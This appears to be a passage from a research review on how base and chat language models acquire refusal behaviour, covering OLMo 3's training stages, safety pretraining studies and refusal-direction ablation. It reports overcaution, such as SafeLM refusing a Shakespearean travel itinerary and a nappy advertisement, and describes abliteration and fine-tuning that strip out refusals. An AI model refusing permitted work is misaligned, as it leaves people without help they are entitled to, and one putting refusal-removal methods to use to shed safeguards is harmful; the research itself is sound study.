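A researcher could run that comparison by making eight versions of one corpus, separately including or leaving out chatbot conversations, developer-added instructions and a safety filter. Training a small model on the same number of tokens from each version would show the effect of each factor and whether some work only in combination. For instance, a filter might do little by itself but have a large effect when the corpus includes chatbot conversations with refusals that the filter leaves in.

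The wording of the replies would also be informative. If chat-like refusals come from chatbot conversations, removing those conversations from the training data should make phrases such as "As an AI language model" disappear. If a filter makes refusal more common by removing examples of compliance, training without the filter should increase compliance but leave the wording of the remaining refusals unchanged.

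A test that takes less compute may already be possible. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that Hugging Face has released the models from its FineWeb data experiments. If these include the models used to compare individual crawls, researchers could give them the same harmful and harmless requests and check whether models trained on crawls from after November 2022 refuse at different rates than those trained on earlier ones. The main obstacle is that these models may be too small to respond coherently, since even Pythia 12B often wrote nonsense.

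## Instruction data in mid-training and the meaning of "base model"

Google and Alibaba describe their training data only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage of OLMo 3, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can therefore check what OLMo 3 trained on before it became a chat model and how its refusals changed as it trained. The version the institute calls a base model has already trained on more than a million examples from a collection made for fine-tuning assistants.

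### What OLMo 3 trains on before post-training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of next-token training for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens from a more selective mix. Long-context extension then trains the smaller model on 50 billion tokens of longer documents and the larger one on 100 billion. The institute releases the resulting models as Olmo 3 Base.

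The mid-training mix looks very different from a web crawl:

| Kind of text | Share of mid-training tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instruction data | 6.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% |

About 58 percent of the mix comes from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, and chat models wrote much of that text. For example, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Most of the synthetic text concerns mathematics, code or general knowledge, like the synthetic text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so refusals are probably rare.

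Most of the instruction data come from Flan, which makes up 5.0 percent of the mix. Flan consists largely of benchmark questions and answers placed in templates, so it probably contains few refusals. The rest, 1.1 percent of the mix, comes from the supervised fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, the institute's earlier chat model. The Tulu 3 data matter more for refusal, since the Tulu model that Du and colleagues tested refused nearly all harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning alone. OLMo 3 trains on about 1.45 million examples from an expanded version of the Tulu 3 data during mid-training.

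Ettinger and colleagues' breakdown of the mix has no separate entry for safety data. If 1 percent of the Tulu examples were refusals, OLMo 3 would have trained on 14,500 of them among 236 million documents. Some of the filtering may also have removed refusals. The researchers checked the existing reasoning traces for safety and filtered out a language model's overt references to itself, which a chatbot might make when declining a request.

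The format of the instruction data affects how researchers should test OLMo 3. In trials with the Tulu data, Ettinger and colleagues found that including a chat template's special tokens made the model produce those tokens in its own answers. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers. They removed the template and separated the messages with blank lines instead. OLMo 3 was therefore trained on many requests followed by a blank line and an assistant's reply. A traditional base model might continue a harmful question and a blank line with more questions, but OLMo 3 could answer as an assistant. Leaving out speaker labels may therefore not be enough to prevent assistant-style answers, though nobody appears to have tested this.

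Two thirds of the long-context data come from the mid-training mix. If the proportions are unchanged, the 7B model trains on another 2 billion tokens of instruction data at this stage, for a total of about 8 billion. That is 0.13 percent of all its training tokens, but they come in the last stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues focused on removing benchmark questions from the later stages because earlier studies suggest that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training. Models may also learn refusals most strongly at that point.

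### Late-stage data in other models

The institute's previous model, OLMo 2, was also trained on instruction data during mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17.0 billion tokens of Flan in that model's mid-training data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a different architecture that reused OLMo 3's mid-training and long-context data. If Olmo Hybrid's base model also refused harmful requests, those refusals would not be independent evidence that base models learn refusal from ordinary text, because both models trained on the same Tulu examples.

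*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that late-stage data can change how a model writes. In the long-context stage, the developers added supervised fine-tuning data for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) and cut the number of long reasoning traces, which had been skewing the model towards reasoning-style output. If reasoning traces can change a model's style before post-training, examples of an assistant declining could plausibly make refusal more common. The comparison is limited, however, because the report doesn't cover refusal, and refusals are usually short, whereas long traces took up a large share of the longest documents.

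### Refusal at six stages of training

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured refusal in six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on harmful requests from AdvBench. They began each reply with the opening of a compliant answer, so the figures measure how often a model refused or gave a warning despite that opening. Their keyword filter flagged outright refusals and cautionary language, such as a warning that something is illegal. They also scored each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

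| Last stage completed | Replies flagged | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 33% | 0.70 |
| Mid-training | 45% | 0.65 |
| Long-context extension | 50% | 0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46% | 0.59 |
| Direct preference optimization | 79% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87% | 0.45 |

A third of the replies were flagged after pretraining, and half after long-context extension. Supervised fine-tuning did not increase this share, and preference optimization increased it the most. With 100 prompts, the 12-point rise during mid-training would be less than two standard errors, and the 17-point rise over mid-training and long-context extension together would be about 2.5.

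The harmfulness scores show that many flagged replies were not refusals. After long-context extension, half of the replies were flagged, and the average harmfulness of all replies was 0.67. Even if every unflagged reply scored the maximum of 1, the flagged replies would have to average at least 0.34 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.67). Many of them probably gave harmful help along with a warning. After pretraining, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.09.

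So the rise from 33 to 50 percent may be mostly due to more warnings. The replies became barely less harmful over those two stages, whereas preference optimization cut average harmfulness by more than half. These results are evidence that base models acquire some of the language of refusal before post-training, but much weaker evidence that mid-training made OLMo 3 withhold help more often.

The compliant opening also makes these rates hard to compare with rates from ordinary prompts. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct was flagged on 35 percent of requests here, but it refused 98 percent of AdvBench requests in Du and colleagues' tests, where the model wrote its own opening. OLMo 3's base model might also refuse more often if it wrote its own opening.

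Even if refusal did increase during mid-training, the checkpoints can't show that instruction data caused it. The same stage made the model better at mathematics and code, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request or writing a coherent warning. Ettinger and colleagues trained two models that could help separate these explanations, one on an intermediate version of the mid-training mix and the other on the same number of tokens without instruction data or reasoning traces. Including those data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7, with gains in every group of tests, but the researchers didn't report refusal rates. Testing both models on harmful and harmless requests would show whether the two kinds of data together affect refusal. A third model, trained with only the Tulu examples removed from the mix, would show whether those examples were responsible.

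### What Qwen's refusals imply about its data

Orgad and colleagues also tested base models from other developers. Their filter flagged 48 percent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 40 percent from Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 23 percent from Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 19 percent from Llama-3.1-8B. They infer that Qwen's pretraining data contain "alignment-relevant examples", and suggest that the models went through at least a partial alignment process.

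The first inference is plausible, but the OLMo 3 results show that the flagged rate is weak evidence for it. OLMo 3 reached 33 percent after pretraining alone, before the institute had added any instruction data. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from another developer, was only seven points higher. Alibaba's report that a chat model wrote some of Qwen2.5's pretraining text is better evidence.

OLMo 3's 33 percent also can't be attributed to ordinary human writing alone, because its pretraining data include PDFs collected up to December 2024 and mathematical web pages up to September 2024, so its web text may contain chatbot conversations. Some of the flagged replies could also be warnings of a kind that people have always written. Using a pretraining-only checkpoint removes the effect of instruction data that developers add later, but not of assistant text that was already on the web.

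The suggestion of a partial alignment process is harder to support. "Alignment" usually means training that deliberately changes a model's behaviour, but a developer might include chat-model text only to improve the model's mathematics, and the model could learn some refusals as a side effect. The flagged rate would be the same whether or not the developer intended those refusals, so we can't infer the developer's intent from it.

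### Three meanings of "base model"

Orgad and colleagues use "OLMo-3-7B-base" for the checkpoint after pretraining, while Ettinger and colleagues use "Olmo 3 Base" for the model after long-context extension. A reader looking up the refusal rate of OLMo 3's base model could therefore find 33 percent or 50 percent in the same results, depending on which definition they use.

Other papers use "base model" for whatever model they start from, as the Hausa study did with a chat model. This usage makes sense in a paper about fine-tuning, but it can mislead readers interested in pretraining.

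A checkpoint's stage name doesn't show whether the model has seen instruction data, because developers run the stages in different orders. Ettinger and colleagues note that Meta extended Llama 3.1's context before mid-training, while Alibaba did so after mid-training for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. GLM-4.5's developers did so after supervised fine-tuning. A "long-context checkpoint" may therefore come before any instruction data, after instruction data in mid-training, or after the model has become a chat model. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, have no released base checkpoint to test.

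### How the label can mislead

The share of flagged replies is 33 percent in OLMo 3's pretraining-only checkpoint, 50 percent in the released base model and 87 percent in the final chat model. Pretraining therefore accounts for 33 points, the two later stages of base-model training for 17, and post-training for 37. A researcher who compared only the released base model and the chat model would likely attribute 50 points to pretraining, including the 17 added while the model was training on assistant data.

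It may also understate the importance of post-training data. The Tulu examples are post-training data that the institute moved to an earlier stage. If they caused the increase, the base model already refuses because it had some of its post-training early, so its refusals don't show that developers can do without such data.

The same problem affects steering experiments. If a chat model's refusal direction worked in Olmo 3 Base, fine-tuning might be strengthening a mechanism from pretraining, as the amplification account holds, or one that instruction data had built during mid-training. Testing the direction in the pretraining-only checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares OLMo-3's base and chat directions, and researchers could repeat that comparison at each checkpoint.

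Researchers who study fine-tuning can make the opposite mistake and credit their own data with something the base model could already do. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) examined which parts of a safety example cause models to refuse harmless questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They chose base versions "to minimize confounding effects from prior instruction tuning".

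A base model is a better choice for this than a chat model, but in other studies Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 refused substantial shares of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim's main comparison is still sound, because they tested each version of the safety data on the same starting models. When the examples explained why a request was harmful but contained no refusal statement, the fine-tuned models answered more harmless questions. The starting models' behavior matters more for measuring the total effect of the 256 examples, which requires a comparison with the untuned models using the same prompts and judge.

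Another of Kim and Kim's experiments suggests that this effect may be small. They gave three of the models example exchanges in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The models complied with 0 to 6 percent of AdvBench requests, depending on the model and the kind of example, compared with 0 to 5 percent for the same three models after fine-tuning. A few demonstrations were therefore enough to make the models refuse nearly all harmful requests without changing their weights.

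The demonstrations also made the models overcautious. The models answered only 49 to 81 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest. They may have picked up a general tendency to refuse from the demonstrations, as Pythia may have from Vicuna's opening text. Even so, the models must already have been capable of much of what the fine-tuning appeared to teach. The experiment can't show whether those abilities came from ordinary text or from assistant data.

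Some researchers who study reasoning have had a similar problem when they apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model and measure how much its mathematics improves. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if the test questions were in the mid-training data, rewards unrelated to correct answers can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers. The training then appears to teach what the model had already seen. This is one reason the institute released a version of OLMo 3 for such experiments, with data it had checked for overlap with the earlier training stages.

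### What to report about a base checkpoint

Researchers who test a base model should name the exact checkpoint and the last training stage it completed. For example, "OLMo 3 7B after long-context extension" lets readers work out whether the model was trained on the Tulu data, which "OLMo 3 7B base" does not. If the developer hasn't disclosed the stages, researchers should say so instead of assuming that the model was trained only on ordinary text.

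The paper should also report what is known about instruction data, reasoning traces and text written by chat models, including their share of each training stage. It is useful to name the models that wrote the text, because some are more likely to refuse than others. If the developer trained the model by distillation, as Google did with Gemma 2 9B, the paper should name the teacher and say whether it had any post-training. The date of the newest text also matters. For OLMo 3 it is June 2025, because the mid-training mix includes a recent crawl of scientific and educational websites.

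Refusal experiments should be reported with both the prompt and the format of the instruction data, because a prompt that matches the format may bring out assistant behaviour that another prompt would not. Testing OLMo 3 with blank lines, with speaker labels and with a chat template would show how much its refusal rate depends on the prompt format.

Before any fine-tuning or steering, researchers should measure how often the checkpoint refuses. They should count warnings separately, since many of OLMo 3's replies flagged as refusals were probably warnings followed by help. If earlier checkpoints are available, running the same test on each would show when refusal appears.

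With open data, researchers can also count the refusals in the training text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched OLMo 3's data for benchmark questions, using a method that would also work for refusals. It sampled 1 percent of the pretraining and mid-training text and examined all of the much smaller post-training sets. A 1 percent sample of the mid-training text would contain about 2.4 million documents. If one document in 10,000 included a refusal, the sample would have about 240 such documents, enough to estimate the total to within roughly 13 percent at 95 percent confidence. The Tulu examples are few enough for a judge model to label every one. The paper left out the long-context data, but a count of refusals should include that data because it repeats so much of the mid-training mix.

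## Pretraining on refusal and safety text by design

The reports on Gemma 2, Qwen and OLMo 3 describe training data without showing how it affected refusal. A few groups have measured the effect of safety text directly by training models from scratch with and without it. Their models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and most of their tests count harmful outputs rather than refusals.

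### SafeLM's training data

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 600 billion tokens. They started from an earlier small model's corpus of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. They scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score.

They kept documents that scored 0. For scores of 1 to 3, a Llama model rewrote the text to explain its risks or put it in context. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. A Llama model also turned these dialogues into articles with moral lessons.

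In many of the dialogues, Maini and colleagues replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as student and teacher. Many kinds of speakers refuse in this training data, so the refusals of a model trained on it may depend less on the label "assistant" than an ordinary base model's do. The researchers don't report testing this.

They also inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful text, at a rate of 5 percent of the text's length, or about 50 tags in a 1,000-token passage. The tag never appeared in safe text, so the model could learn to predict it whenever a text became harmful.

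### A test for models that only continue text

Maini and colleagues tested base models without writing a dialogue by turning harmful requests into the openings of harmful texts. For example, a request for a phishing email could become the first line of one. They measured how often the model continued with harmful content. A model trained on the unmodified corpus did so 44 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the safety-pretrained model.

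These figures are weak evidence of how often either model would refuse, because the prompts contain no requests to decline. The standard model wrote something safe 56 percent of the time without any added refusal dialogues. A model could also decline requests in a dialogue and still continue a harmful text.

The most direct test of the refusal dialogues would be to give both base models harmful and harmless requests in dialogue form, as Kissane and colleagues did with Gemma and Qwen. Maini and colleagues report no such test. They also report no results for harmless openings, so a model that turned every text into a warning would do well on their completion test.

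### Separating the data from the search

SafeLM can also generate text with SafeBeam, a search method that uses the harmfulness tag. At each step, SafeBeam extends several candidate texts by one token and computes the probability that the tag would come next. It discards the half with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the rest. Because it always discards half, whatever the probabilities are, it can discard safe candidates and keep harmful ones.

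The search, which runs outside the network, links recognising harm to acting on it. With SafeBeam, a model that predicts the tag accurately but would otherwise keep writing harmful text can produce safer text without any change in its own tendency to write harmful text. Maini and colleagues report results with the search separately, so the 11 percent appears to come from ordinary generation and to reflect the training data alone.

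They don't break that figure down by type of data. They made their step-by-step comparison after fine-tuning every model on conversations that included safety examples and then on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training on harmless data like GSM8K often weakens refusal. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on four standard tests after both rounds of fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
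|---|---|
| Unmodified corpus | 38.8% |
| Documents that scored 0 only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8% |

The added text lowered the rate from 38.8 to 20.0 percent. The tags, presumably combined with SafeBeam, lowered it by another 12 points. The rewritten documents account for 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues for 8.5, and moral education for 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. Each gain may depend on what the researchers had already added.

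Keeping only safe documents made the result worse. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found something similar before any fine-tuning. They trained models of the same size on safe documents and introduced the safety text at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received the safety text was the least safe on the completion test.

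This counts against Lawrence Chan's guess that safety filtering helps explain why Gemma 2's base models refuse. But Google's filter may work differently, and a completion test might miss an effect on refusals in dialogue.

The safest base models under ordinary sampling first received safety text after 20 or 60 percent of training. The model that started at 60 percent had only 240 billion tokens of training left, so more safety text did not reliably make a model safer. If late exposure is this effective, the instruction data that developers add in mid-training could affect a base model more than its small share of the tokens suggests.

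### Safety labels inside the text

Whereas SafeLM's developers rewrote harmful documents, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, kept the original text and added safety labels to it. They divided each document into segments of up to 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. They placed the label after the segment and, if it was unsafe, included the kind of harm. After each unsafe label they added an end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop there.

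They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The base model without labels had a harmful completion rate of 9.89 percent on the harmful openings that Maini and colleagues released. Labels reduced this to 2.92 percent, and adding a short hint about what the next segment should say reduced it further to 1.01 percent.

The labels contain no refusals. A model trained on them can avoid harmful text by labelling its own output unsafe and stopping, without writing "I can't help with that". The result is still relevant to the amplification account because it suggests that next-token training can teach a model to change its behaviour when it recognises harm, before any fine-tuning. In this case the change is to stop, and the researchers built the link between recognising harm and stopping into the training text.

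The results of the two studies aren't comparable. Li and colleagues' untreated model scored 9.89 percent, which looks safer than the 11 percent for Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model, but the two groups used different training text in different amounts and may have scored the completions differently. Li and colleagues didn't include SafeLM in this test, so nobody has shown which method makes the safer base model.

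### Refusing harmless requests

Li and colleagues compared the chat versions and found that SafeLM refused too many harmless requests. On 300 everyday instructions, a judge model rated 88.66 percent of SafeLM's replies as helpful, compared with 93.67 percent for the baseline and 96.00 percent for the model with safety labels. SafeLM refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that it would be culturally inappropriate. It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies.

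The gap between SafeLM and the baseline is about two standard errors. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.12 percent under strict marking and the baseline scored 27.36 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this to refusals too. However, the models had different post-training data, which could explain both results as easily as SafeLM's pretraining could.

Safety pretraining looked better in tests that held post-training fixed. Maini and colleagues found that it made the chat model more helpful on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Sam and colleagues found that introducing safety text earlier slightly increased compliance with everyday requests under ordinary sampling, but slightly increased refusals with SafeBeam. SafeLM as released may well refuse too much, but these comparisons make the pretraining text a less likely cause.

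All of these figures describe chat models, so they don't show how the base models treat harmless requests.

### What survives later training

After fine-tuning on conversations with safety examples, all of Maini and colleagues' models gave few harmful answers. The differences between them reappeared after the mathematics training, when the standard model's rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled and SafeLM's rose only slightly. Since the fine-tuning data were almost the same, the pretraining data must have caused the difference. The model could have learned a lasting habit in pretraining, or pretraining could have helped it learn more durable refusals from the later safety examples.

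Li and colleagues put safety labels in the pretraining text, the fine-tuning text, both or neither, to separate the effects of the two stages. They tested the chat models on harmful requests, starting each reply with the opening of a compliant answer. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model counted as harmful compliance.

| | No labels in fine-tuning | Labels in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
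| No labels in pretraining | 64.24% | 17.68% |
| Labels in pretraining | 65.45% | 7.47% |

Labels in pretraining alone had no lasting benefit. The base model was safer on the completion test, but the effect disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning. With labels in both stages, the model complied less than half as often as with labels in fine-tuning alone. Labels in pretraining therefore helped, but only when fine-tuning used the same format.

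This complicates the amplification account, because fine-tuning can remove a safety behaviour that the base model already has instead of strengthening it. Likewise, a base model's way of refusing might have little effect on its chat model if post-training teaches a different form of refusal. That would fit the results for Gemma 2 9B, where the base model refused but the direction taken from it had little effect on the chat model.

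The labels were also fragile under further fine-tuning. After training on school mathematics, the model gave harmful answers 20.75 percent of the time, but it gave none if the researchers had mixed in about 30 of its earlier fine-tuning examples and prompted each reply to begin with a safety label. After training on harmful examples, the rate was 79.50 percent without these two measures and 7.00 percent with them. The variant with added hints was fragile too, as its rate rose from zero to 33.50 percent after mathematics training without reflections in the data.

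### Two ways to produce the behaviour

The completion tests show that deliberately adding safety text to the pretraining data is enough to make a small base model write less harmful text, but not that such text caused refusals in Gemma 2, Qwen 1.5 or any other commercial base model. Those models may have learned to refuse from something else, as LLaMA 1 refused without deliberately added safety text.

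The amount of text matters too. The rewritten documents for SafeLM contain more than 100 billion tokens, about a sixth as many as the whole training run used. Chatbot conversations on the web, or the instruction data in OLMo 3's later stages, make up a far smaller share of training data. To connect these experiments to commercial models, researchers would need to repeat them with refusal dialogues at realistic frequencies, perhaps one document in 100,000, and find the frequency at which the base model starts to refuse.

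Li and colleagues also provide evidence that models can learn to refuse without seeing refusals in pretraining. They invented a set of drugs, each of which causes certain safe or unsafe outcomes, and pretrained models with 135 million parameters on sentences describing these causes and effects. The sentences contained no refusals. In fine-tuning, the models learned to decline when a user asked which drug would cause an unsafe outcome. All of them then refused direct requests of this kind, whichever version of the pretraining data they had seen.

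Fine-tuning can therefore create refusals in a model that has seen no earlier examples, at least when the world is simple and the sentences follow templates. This supports the possibility behind the connection account, but it doesn't show that real chat models learn the same way, because their pretraining data already contains many examples of people declining things. A chat model that refuses reliably could have learned to do so from fine-tuning alone or by building on those examples.

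### Looking for a refusal direction

No one appears to have looked for a refusal direction in the base models from these experiments. The closest result on base models comes from Sam and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate safe from harmful web documents. The documents were easiest to separate in models trained on safety text from the start, especially when the text included tags. Yet under ordinary sampling, the base models that received it later were the safest. Representing harm more clearly did not by itself make a model act more safely, although SafeBeam, which relies on that representation, worked best when the safety text was introduced from the start.

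In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) searched for a refusal direction in only the fine-tuned versions of six of Maini and colleagues' models. They removed the direction and counted refusals on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The model trained on safe and rewritten documents then refused many fewer harmful prompts. The model trained on the full recipe, with refusal dialogues and tags, refused nearly as many as before.

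Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the full recipe spreads safety across more of the model's representations. But if their code follows the method they describe, the full model may instead have kept its refusals because they removed the wrong direction. Arditi and colleagues subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean. Agnihotri and colleagues describe subtracting each group's own mean from its activations, then taking the direction in which the combined activations vary most. If the harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), this moves both means to (0, 0) and erases the difference of (3, 4) that Arditi and colleagues would use. The remaining direction could reflect topic or length.

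SafeLM's recipe would allow a better test of where refusal comes from than most commercial models, because the researchers know which base models trained on refusal dialogues. They could compute a difference-in-means direction in each base model, using requests in dialogue form, and ablate that direction in the chat model made from that base model. If refusal learned in pretraining carries over, ablation should prevent more refusals in the chat model whose base trained on the dialogues than in the one whose base trained on the unmodified corpus. If ablation worked equally well in both, the direction would more likely represent harm, which both base models could have learned without the added refusals.
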